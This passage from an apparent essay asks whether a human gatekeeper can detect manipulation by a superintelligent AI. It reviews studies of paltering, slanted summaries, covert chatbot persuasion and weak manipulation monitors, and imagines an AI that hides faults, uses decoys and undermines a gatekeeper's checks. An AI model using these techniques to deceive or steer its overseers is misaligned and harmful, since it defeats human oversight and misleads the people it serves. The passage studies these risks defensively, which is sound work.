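Knowing what the AI could have disclosed is harder. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model costs less over its lifetime, counting purchase price and fuel. A buyer knows that furnaces also need repairs, so he can ask why the chart leaves them out. Ines can ask about the April storm because she knows there was one. But a superintelligence may know of faults in the switches that no engineer has imagined, and she won't notice that it hasn't mentioned them.

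She could assume the worst about everything the AI hasn't mentioned, but it will always have left something out, so she would never say yes. Or she could demand all its information. It might then give her ten million pages of logs, and she would depend on it to tell her which ones mattered.

A listener can sometimes learn everything the speaker knows, even without knowing in advance how much that is. Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, analyses a speaker who does research in secret but has only a limited ability to misreport it. In equilibrium, the listener is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the speaker discovered. The listener still doesn't learn what the speaker chose not to find out, which is how the prosecutor gets his extra convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he would do just as well if the law let him withhold results, as long as the judge knew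 which investigation he had run and could verify whatever he reported. Under those conditions, the judge's scepticism can force him to reveal the results anyway.

People also tend to be less sceptical than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, which a gatekeeper making one irreversible decision doesn't get.

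### Paltering

Speakers who want to hide something can say something else that is true instead of staying silent. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. It gives the example of Bill Clinton, who told an interviewer in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The present tense made this true, since the relationship had ended months earlier.

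In their main experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth up to $52 million for housing and more than $60 million for commercial development. The students knew that the buyer ran a residential firm, and they earned a real bonus that rose with the sale price. The researchers prompted them to ask whether the buyer planned to develop the land commercially. The buyer always did. Some buyers admitted this and some denied it. The rest paltered, with answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

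| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept | Trust in the buyer, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 4.67 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 5.05 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 4.82 |

The palter worked about as well as the lie, and the small differences between them could be due to chance. The sellers also rated their trust before they learned the truth, and those differences could be due to chance too. An envelope then revealed the buyer's plan. Sellers who had heard a palter now rated the buyer's honesty at 2.98 out of 7, compared with 5.99 among those who had heard the truth. They recognised the trick easily once they had the missing fact, but nothing in the conversation had made them suspicious.

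These sellers had a better question to ask than most gatekeepers will, but it didn't help them, because few noticed that the buyer hadn't answered it. Insisting on a yes or no might have helped, though the experiment didn't test this. The buyer would have had to either tell the truth or lie outright, and a fact-checker can catch a lie.

Many people find paltering easier to justify than lying. In another of the experiments, 550 people recruited online imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. When a buyer asked about problems, they could answer honestly or give a misleading reply. 55% chose the misleading reply when it was a lie, compared with 71% when it was a true remark about how well the car had started in the cold, even though the true remark gave them a smaller chance of a bonus than the lie would have. An AI trained only to avoid false statements could still palter.

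Francesca Gino, one of the paper's co-authors, has since faced accusations of fabricating data in other work, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a web page recording who collected the data for this paper, three of her four co-authors say she took no part in collecting the data for either of these two experiments, and the fourth didn't know.

### What a goal does to a factual summary

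Language models also slant true information, even when nobody asks them to mislead. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as a family choosing health insurance. Each scenario came with three favourable facts and three adverse ones. The researchers had each model summarise the facts twice. One prompt asked for a neutral summary, and the other gave the model an institutional role and a goal, such as increasing enrolment in the plan. They tested 12 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, DeepSeek v4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

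The models included 99.6% of the adverse facts in the neutral summaries and 98.5% in those written with a goal. But the goal changed the order and wording of the facts. The share of pairs in which the favourable fact came before the adverse one rose by about 11 percentage points. An AI judge also scored the wording of each fact from −1 (worked against the goal) to 1 (helped it), and the average score rose by 0.2. The wording shifted towards the goal in all 12 configurations.

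In one of the insurance summaries, the model changed "$8,900", the most the family could have to pay in a year, to "just $8,900". It described the lack of cover outside the plan's network, except in listed emergencies, as an "emergency safety net". It also added that this restriction kept premiums low, which none of the six facts supported. A fact-checker could have caught that claim, but one who looked only for false or missing facts would have missed most of the slant.

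Larger models and those that reason before answering weren't consistently more neutral. The slant was strongest in scenarios about media, workplaces and finance, and close to zero for most models in legal ones. Telling two of the smaller models not to soften or amplify any fact cut the shift in wording by a little under two thirds. But a speaker that wanted to slant a summary would have no reason to follow that instruction.

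The study measured what models write and didn't test whether the slant changes people's decisions. In its only human check, two annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which one in each pair was written with a goal. In 56% of their judgements on the pairs with the highest distortion scores, they said the summary written with a goal gave a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted. The figure was 14% for the lowest-scoring pairs. The annotators had all six facts and a neutral summary for comparison, which a gatekeeper wouldn't normally have.

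### True fragments and unsupported conclusions

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, studied models as readers. They chose 1,090 false or unverified rumours from old Twitter posts about six news events. Three copies of GPT-4.1-mini then worked together to make each rumour seem plausible without stating it. One selected true material and wrote a narrative, another cut the narrative into short posts and ordered them, and the third checked the facts and asked for revisions. A separate model read the posts and reported its conclusions. The researchers showed it the rumour only after that, and asked whether the posts supported it.

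Twelve of the 14 reader models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one example, the posts placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, near the start of the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and later reported his death. The reader concluded that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths. For rumours about that attack, the full procedure succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 27% when a single model did the whole job from one prompt. Careful arrangement seems to have mattered a lot, although the single model also had fewer chances to revise.

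Adding more readers didn't solve the problem. When five readers voted, the majority still accepted between 60% and 75% of the rumours, depending on the type of model. Another model that saw the posts and the five readers' reports accepted 58% to 70%. The readers had all seen the same selection, so their agreement added little evidence, like the agreement among the followers of Goldman's guru.

These results are not direct evidence about people, since no person read the posts. Most of the readers were small or old models. Accepting a rumour was always unjustified, but not always a factual error, because some of the rumours were merely unverified and may have been true.

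Hu and colleagues also built a monitor, which raises an alarm if a set of posts pushes a claim strongly but no single post would establish it. It flagged 91% of the misleading sets and 4% of ordinary reports about the same events, listed in the order they appeared. These results mostly show that the monitor can tell when someone has arranged the posts to support a claim, which a gatekeeper usually knows already.

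Telling a misleading case from an equally one-sided case for something true is harder. The researchers used the same procedure to build sets of posts around true claims, and the monitor found a post that directly established the claim in only 39% of them, compared with 6% of the sets for rumours. If you picked one set of each kind at random and guessed that the one with more such posts supported the true claim, you would be right about 66% of the time, counting ties as coin flips. Many true conclusions depend on several facts together, which the monitor can miss because it checks the posts one at a time.

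When the reader models got the monitor's warnings and could also answer "uncertain", their decisions improved by 6 to 29 percentage points. At best, they were right 68% to 77% of the time. But about two thirds of the claims were rumours, so a reader that rejected everything would have scored 66%.

### Finding what the speaker left out

To detect selective disclosure, Ines would need the evidence that the AI left out, which isn't in the transcript. She could find the April storm in the trial logs if her crews had kept their own copy. To catch slanted wording too, she could give the logs to an engineer who doesn't know what the AI recommends and compare the engineer's summary with the AI's. An opposing AI with access to the logs might find the storm faster, unless it had a hidden aim of its own.

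None of this would show what a trial that nobody ran would have found, so she also needs to choose some of the trials herself. But she can choose only trials she can think of, and if only the AI knows about a fault, the evidence she is missing may exist only inside the AI.

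## Can people tell by introspection that they are being manipulated?

Ines can examine her own thinking, even though she can't look inside the AI. If the picture of her father's ward made her want to sign, and the blackout figures didn't, perhaps she can notice this and give the picture less weight. She could do this alone, without trial logs or a second AI.

She knows that she is convinced, but to detect manipulation by introspection she would also have to know what convinced her, which is a matter of cause and effect. If she says that the four-minute repair at the hospital persuaded her, she implies that she would have been less persuaded without it, and she can't rerun the conversation to find out. Psychologists can come close by exposing one group of people to an influence, withholding it from another, and comparing the difference in behaviour with what people say influenced them.

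### What people say moved them

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected many such comparisons and added their own. In one, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them.

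An experiment that Maier published in 1931 is closer to the gatekeeper's problem. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically had the idea within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third said that his hint had helped. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had already found to be useless. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and denied that the real one had.

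An AI could use a decoy in the same way. If it gives Ines a reasonable argument about repair times along with the picture of the ward, and the picture persuades her, she may well think the argument did.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who are asked for their reasons don't observe their own thinking, but judge which causes would be plausible, as an outsider would. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job application in which they varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers gave the applicant four ratings and said how each detail had affected them. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings. For three of the ratings, including how much readers liked the applicant, their reports had little or no relation to the real effects, with correlations of −0.31,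 0.14 and 0.11. For the intelligence rating, the correlation was 0.94, but the outsiders' guesses were just as good, at 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

If they are right, a colleague who read the transcript could say what moved Ines about as well as she could. Both would be good at recognizing an influence that was conspicuous and an obvious cause of her decision, such as a threat, but bad at recognizing the effect of the order of the facts or the warmth of the AI's tone. In another of the experiments, students watched a lecturer behave either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent, which was the same in both, and insisted that the accent had made them like him less. Ines could similarly believe that the AI's good arguments made her like it, when liking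 it made her think the arguments were good.

People can also believe they were influenced when they weren't. When a power saw was running outside a film screening, 55% of the viewers said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, but it had no detectable effect on the ratings. So if Ines feels that something in the conversation swayed her, she may be wrong.

Critics dispute how much these experiments prove. A commentary on Newell and Shanks's *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) points out that the shoppers may have worked from left to right, switching to the next pair whenever it was as good as the last. If so, position did not cause their choices, and they were right to deny that it did. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that they chose situations where they expected people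 to be wrong.

*Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* more directly challenges the claim that people have no access to their own reasoning. Its five studies used computational models to work out how people had made a series of choices, and compared the results with how people thought they had made them. Accuracy varied a lot, but people were often highly accurate, and they did better than informed observers, which is the test that Nisbett and Wilson set. The claim therefore looks too strong. But someone may know well how they trade one advantage against another and still miss an influence designed to escape their notice.

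### Defending opinions they never gave

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found that people will explain choices they didn't make. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used a card trick to swap in the other one. According to *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin et al., 2013), people noticed only 13% of the swaps at once, and 26% counting those they mentioned later. Johansson's team called this choice blindness.

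People can also miss changes to their stated moral views, which they might be expected to guard more closely than a weak preference between two strangers' faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people in a park rated how far they agreed with 12 moral statements. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements, so that someone who had opposed government surveillance of email now appeared to support it. When participants read their answers aloud, they noticed about 41% of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. On at least one statement, 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said minutes before. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no better at noticing. Participants noticed more often when they had given the reversed statement an extreme rating, but they still missed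 almost a third of those reversals.

During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered about seven of each voter's 12 policy answers, so that the total favoured the coalition the voter opposed (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). Voters corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted the false total as their own. Their voting intentions then moved towards the other side by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 2 points among voters whose answers were unaltered. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* describes a smaller experiment in Argentina, in which people noticed 40% of the changes and none of those who already had a preferred presidential candidate changed their vote. A false record of someone's opinions can apparently shift their voting decision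 in some elections but not in others.

An AI that keeps the minutes of a long discussion could lead someone to defend a position she never took. Suppose Ines said she could accept one serious failure in a thousand years, and the AI's summary gives the figure as one in a hundred years. If she doesn't notice the change, she may start producing reasons for the looser standard, and she will find them easy to believe because she came up with them herself.

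Some people who seem not to notice a manipulation may notice it but not say so. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, and the experimenters swapped eight of each person's 30 choices. People reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After learning about the trick, they picked out the swapped pairs from a sheet of all 30, and almost never picked a pair that hadn't been swapped. Counting both kinds of report, they detected 92% of the swaps. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned, much as they did at those they had. Ten people reported nothing during the experiment but later remembered nearly seven swaps each on average. Nine of them said they had assumed that the false results were part of the experiment.

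Grassi and colleagues conclude that choice blindness is mostly a reluctance to speak up. This fits an experiment in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, where 87 adolescents reported only about 10% of the swaps at the time but more than half afterwards. It fits the moral survey less well, because few people there said they had noticed something, even when given several chances afterwards. The photographs were vivid, and eight swaps in 30 trials gave people many chances to become suspicious.

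If people notice more than they say, a gatekeeper can improve by immediately reporting anything odd. But in several of these experiments, people who noticed a change blamed themselves, thinking they had misread the question or pressed the wrong key. Ines would have to report even what she thinks was her own mistake, which is what she is least likely to mention.

Interviewing people about how they made a choice may also help them detect manipulation. Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces on 30 people. Before turning over one of the swapped photographs, they interviewed the person, who was asked to go back to the moment of seeing the two faces and describe how they had looked at them, compared them and decided. The interviewer never asked why, because that question tends to produce justifications. People detected 80% of the swaps after the interview, compared with 33%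 without it.

That is a large improvement, but it may have come from better memory. Anyone who spends half an hour recalling a face is more likely to notice when it has been swapped for another, whether or not they know why they chose it. The interviewers also knew which photographs were swapped. Each interview took 17 to 45 minutes to cover a choice that had typically taken about three seconds. A colleague who questioned Ines this way after a two-hour conversation with the AI could cover only a few moments of it, and she would have to know which ones mattered.

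### What it takes to correct an influence

People who notice an influence on their judgment still have to correct for it. In 1994, Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke described what it takes to correct an unwanted influence, which they called mental contamination. People must know that the influence occurred, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust their judgment accordingly. Someone who managed each of these four things seven times in ten, independently of the others, would correct their judgment properly about one time in four. Because all four are necessary, an AI could prevent the correction by blocking any one of them.

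The AI can hide its influence from her by giving her a decoy, or by leaving something out, as it did with the April storm.

It can also make her welcome the influence. She loves her father, and if the AI says that a good engineer never forgets the people behind the figures, she may regard the picture as moral seriousness and see no reason to correct for it. People also tend to think that others need correcting more than they do. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) found that people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American. Those who had rated themselves as better than average insisted that their ratings were accurate, even after reading how the bias could have affected them. Pronin and Matthew Kugler later traced this partly to introspection. People judge others' bias by their behavior, but they look for their own bias in their thoughts and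 find no sign of it. If Nisbett and Wilson are even roughly right about how little people can see of their own thinking, finding no sign of bias there is weak evidence of being unbiased.

The hardest part is probably knowing how large an influence was. Ines needs to know what she would have believed without it, and she may not remember what she believed before. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had freely chosen to do so came to agree more with what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said their opinion had been the same. If Ines wrote down 5% before the conversation, she can see how far she has moved, but she still has to decide how much of the change came from good evidence.

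Warning people about an influence doesn't reliably protect them from it. Wilson and Brekke, quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), review experiments in which researchers drew people's attention to a biasing influence. Awareness removed the bias in some experiments, but in others people adjusted too little. Even a correction of the right size may fail against an adversary that anticipates it. If an AI expects a person to lower their confidence in its claims by ten points, it can aim to raise that confidence by ten points more. If it wants the person to reject a true warning from someone else, it can make the warning look manipulative so that the person overcorrects.

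The last condition is being able to adjust. Ines may know that the picture of the ward is distorting her view and still see it whenever she thinks about waiting until morning. The gatekeepers who lost the box games also knew about the attempt. But she can adjust what she does even if her feelings stay the same. She can feel sure that signing is right and still leave the form unsigned, if she has accepted beforehand that feeling sure isn't enough reason to sign.

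### Training people to notice

Training could help people notice an influence and want to correct it. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues taught students to distinguish advertisements that cite a real authority on the product from those that present someone as an authority who isn't one. After the training, students found the dishonest advertisements less persuasive and the honest ones more so. The effect carried over to advertisements they hadn't seen before, lasted beyond the training session and appeared outside the laboratory. It was strongest when the researchers first showed the students that a dishonest advertisement had fooled them.

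This suggests that Ines would learn more from losing a practice game against a persuasive AI than from a lecture on manipulation. But the students had a simple rule: they could ask whether the person in the advertisement was an expert on the product. Ines has no equally simple way to tell an honest superintelligence from a manipulative one.

Psychologists have also tried inoculation, which William McGuire developed in the early 1960s. People see a weakened form of a misleading argument, along with a refutation, so that they can resist the full version later. Recent versions teach people to recognize general manipulation techniques, such as stirring up emotion or inventing experts, often through a game in which the player spreads fake news. Maertens and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, found that the benefit of one such game lasted at least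 three months when they tested players regularly but faded within two months when they didn't, so a gatekeeper would need regular practice.

It is less clear that these games teach people to tell true from false. *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that players had mostly become more reluctant to call any news reliable, including true news. A gatekeeper trained this way would reject more arguments, both manipulative and honest.

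The students in Sagarin and colleagues' experiments did better than that, since their trust in honest advertisements rose. So training can improve people's judgment when the trick is known and has a recognisable mark. It is harder to see how anyone could train Ines against a technique that no human has thought of.

### When the feeling of understanding ends the search

The discussion so far assumes that Ines looks for an influence, but she may not, because people stop examining an argument once they feel they understand it. Nguyen (2021) argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* that this gives manipulators a reason to target the feeling of understanding.

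Nobody has time to examine every question fully, so people need a rough signal that they have thought enough. Nguyen suggests that we use confusion as a signal to keep thinking and clarity as a signal that we can stop. This usually works, because understanding something tends to make it feel clear. But something can also feel clear when we don't understand it. For example, people are more likely to believe a statement in a legible typeface, although the typeface doesn't affect whether the statement is true.

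To fake understanding, a manipulator has to reproduce what real understanding feels like. Scattered facts should suddenly fit together, and the listener should then find it easy to explain new cases and pass the explanation on. Nguyen's main example is the conspiracy theory, which explains almost any event, including its critics' objections. Unlike an honest teacher, a manipulator can make the explanation as neat as they like, because it doesn't have to be true. It also doesn't have to survive a full investigation, because it only has to feel clear before the listener reaches the first flaw.

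This gives the AI some control over when Ines stops checking. It could explain blackouts with one elegant diagram that lets her work out the cause of every past failure herself, which would make her feel that she had mastered the subject. It could also make something harmless confusing, such as the billing system, so that she spends the afternoon on that. The AI would have influenced which questions she asked, even though she came up with them herself.

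Nguyen presents this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. People also have good reason to rely on clarity. Nguyen cites an analysis by Reber and Unkelbach, who found that accepting statements that are easy to process is a good rule when most of the statements people encounter are true, and that the rule works better as the share of true statements rises. That is reassuring in ordinary life, but an AI with a hidden aim could use a long record of true statements to make Ines trust the feeling of clarity.

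Nguyen recommends being suspicious of ideas that feel too satisfying, just as people have learned to be wary of snacks that taste too good. When an explanation suddenly seems to make sense of everything, Ines could take that as a reason to examine it more closely. This takes little effort and would probably catch a clumsy manipulator. But correct explanations can feel just as satisfying, so she would often be suspicious of the truth. An AI that knew her rule could also leave a few small problems in its explanation for her to find and resolve.

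### Can a mind under attack check itself?

Nguyen wants people to recognise false clarity by feel, but any introspective check for manipulation relies on judgment that the manipulation may have distorted. Suppose Ines asks herself whether the AI has distorted her judgment, and concludes that it hasn't. She used that same judgment to reach her conclusion, and she would use it again in every further check. If the AI had distorted her judgment thoroughly enough, she could pass every test she set herself.

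As it stands, this argument proves too much. Everybody has to assess their own reasoning by reasoning, whether or not they have ever talked to an AI. If that were enough to make Ines's judgment worthless, nobody could trust their judgment about anything, including the argument itself. In a later paper, Nguyen points out that limited beings can't make their thinking invulnerable, and have to rely on shortcuts and on one another. So the lack of a guarantee can't be a special objection to Ines's self-examination.

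A weaker version of the argument survives because manipulation, unlike an ordinary mistake, can adapt to the way people look for it. Suppose Ines examines herself after every conversation with an AI and feels fine after 90% of the honest ones and 60% of the manipulative ones. If she starts out thinking the AI is equally likely to be honest or manipulative, feeling fine should raise her confidence in its honesty from 50% to 60%. Now suppose the AI learns which kinds of manipulation she notices and uses only the others. Her introspection would be no worse, but she would feel fine after about 90% of the manipulative conversations too, so the feeling would no longer be evidence that the AI was honest.

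The argument also assumes that whatever distorts Ines's judgment on one question distorts it on all of them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two lines of equal length look unequal. People can discover that the lines are equal with a ruler, even though they read it with the same eyes, because the arrowheads change how long the lines look but not which number is next to the end of each line. Likewise, Ines may be wrong about whether the handover is safe and still be able to see that she wrote 5% yesterday and would write 60% today. She can ask what new evidence explains the difference and have someone else look at that evidence.

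A superintelligence might also try to undermine the note. Even if Ines reads the 5% correctly, the AI could persuade her that the figure no longer matters because she has learned so much since she wrote it. She would be safer if she gave the note to a colleague who never talks to the AI, and couldn't sign without that colleague's agreement.

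## How often do people notice AI steering them, and would a superintelligence be noticed less?

In the past two years, researchers have measured how often people notice when a chatbot steers them, which is more direct evidence about AI than the studies with swapped photographs and identical stockings. The results can be compared with older research on people lying to each other.

### How well people spot lies

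People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who worked in real time without training or special aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, recognising 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

A judge like this learns little from feeling that someone is lying, because 47% of lies and 39% of true statements produce that feeling, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If Ines thought an answer had a 5% chance of being a lie, feeling that it was one should raise her estimate to about 6%.

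The overall score also depends on what share of the statements are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), which reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data, points out that these experiments typically use half lies and half truths. People tend to believe what they hear, so they score better when most of it is true. At the rates above, a judge who heard one lie in 20 statements would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 47% for a judge who heard only lies. If an AI answers every routine question honestly and lies only about the one that matters, Ines could have a good overall record and still be more likely than not to miss that lie.

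Two common explanations for why people do so badly are that they may look for the wrong signs, or that liars may give few signs to look for. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both with meta-analyses, one of which covered 66 behavioural cues in 153 samples. People were much more likely to think someone was lying if that person seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). Ines would struggle under either explanation, because a superintelligence would seem competent whether or not it was honest, and a text conversation removes the face and voice that might have given a human liar away.

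### Choosing a book

Lies are only one way to steer people. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied steering more generally in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. In their study, 2,012 Americans who read e-books each chose one from a catalogue of about 5,500, expecting to receive it. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

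Afterwards, the participants said whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Salvi and colleagues scored each participant by the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and gave zero to anyone who reported no bias. The detection accuracy in this table is the average score.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
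| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the search page had little or no effect. The persuading chatbot nearly tripled that rate, and most people didn't notice. When it also tried to hide what it was doing, detection accuracy fell by almost half. It persuaded fewer people that way, but still far more than the neutral chatbot did.

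Most of the failures came from people who noticed nothing. People who suspected something could usually work out what the chatbot was promoting. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuading chatbot said it had favoured anything, but 80% of the books named by those who noticed were sponsored. With the chatbot that hid its intent, 14.6% noticed a bias, and 68% of the books they named were sponsored.

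Failing to notice any bias was very weak evidence that the chatbot was neutral. The published figures imply that about 10% of people reported a bias even when the chatbot described every book neutrally. Suppose a user thinks she is equally likely to be talking to the neutral chatbot or the one that hides its persuasion. If she notices no bias, her probability that it is persuading her should fall only from 50% to about 49%.

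The warning and labels roughly doubled detection accuracy, but the fall in persuasion, from 61.2% to 55.5%, could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't take them into account when weighing the chatbot's recommendations.

The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but they also undersold the others by attaching caveats to them far more often and describing many of them flatly. These two habits predicted a successful sale better than any form of praise did. The chatbots rarely made things up. Their underselling resembles the AI's account of its record in storms, which worked mainly by leaving things out. A reader watching for a hard sell could easily miss this underselling.

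The stakes were low, and a sponsored book might have suited the reader as well as any other. People may be more alert when a bad choice could hurt them. But the researchers asked directly, and only after the choice, whether the system had been biased, which probably prompted some people to consider bias for the first time. Ines would have to think of the question herself before signing.

### Hidden aims without obvious tactics

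In a smaller experiment, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical problems about money or emotions, such as what to buy or how to handle a conflict. Each problem had one option that was clearly good for the person choosing and three that were clearly harmful. People rated the options, discussed them with an AI and rated them again. One AI tried to help. Another secretly aimed to promote a harmful option. The third had the same kind of aim and a list of psychological tactics to use, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

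People shifted towards a harmful option in about 60% of the financial cases with either manipulative AI, compared with 28% with the helpful AI (36% in the paper's abstract). In the emotional cases, the figures were about 42% and 13%. The list of tactics made no detectable difference to how often people shifted.

Using tactics may have made the AI's manipulation easier to notice. Nobody asked the participants about ulterior motives, but some mentioned them anyway. In the financial cases, 13.2% of people mentioned them when the AI had only a hidden aim, and 28.9% did when it also used tactics, a difference of roughly six people in groups of about 38. In the emotional cases, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the helpful AI, and these differences could be due to chance. At least three quarters of every manipulated group called the AI helpful. More people may have had suspicions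 that they didn't mention, as happened in the experiments on choice blindness.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for advice on an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with personal data. In some conversations, the model had a secret aim. Some aims were beneficial and others were harmful, such as making the person dependent on AI. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that they would move towards the harmful belief.

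Shen and colleagues then scored the conversations with four existing automated methods for judging manipulation and persuasion, to see whether the scores correlated with how far people's beliefs had moved. The only score that did was a general rating of how persuasive the AI had been, and the correlation was just 0.14. The methods may still be good at recognising manipulative language, which most of them were built to do. But manipulative language can fail to change anyone's mind, and people's beliefs can shift a great deal without it.

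The largest of these studies, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Two groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side of a question. For one group, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other, they gave it only the covert goal of persuading people and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. A third group read one-sided information cards instead.

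In the policy experiments, another AI checked every reply for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and 8.8% when it had only the goal. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but did not differ significantly from each other. The finance results were mostly the same. In health, however, the version instructed to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the goal-only version.

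Appeals to fear or guilt seemed to backfire, as conversations containing them were less likely to change people's beliefs and behaviour. Conversations in which the AI disparaged another group or made people doubt their surroundings were more likely to change their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues didn't control when each cue appeared, so Gemini may have appealed to guilt with people who were already resisting. Even so, a gatekeeper who had learned to watch for appeals to fear or guilt could feel safe in many of the conversations that were changing their beliefs.

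### AI against expert persuaders

These studies compare AIs with neutral software or with one another. Knowing how far AI already exceeds the best human persuaders helps in judging what lies above human ability. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, people rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted for typically 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table compares five groups of human persuaders with AIs such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each effect is measured relative to a chat on an unrelated topic.

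| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (points) | How much further AI moved it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them came back for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

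The AIs lost their advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held them to the debaters' message length and speed. A debater's message averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while an AI without those limits sent 294 words in under a second. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims the AIs made per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. This fits the effect of slowing the AIs down, but it doesn't prove that the claims did the persuading, since longer, faster replies differ in other ways too.

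The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", but these ratings were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (correlation 0.05). Someone who reads 37 claims in 15 minutes has little chance to check any of them.

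The AI's advantage also held when people were giving away small sums of real money. People who had talked to an AI gave Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did. Those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7 pence more than the control group.

### The case that a superintelligence would go unnoticed

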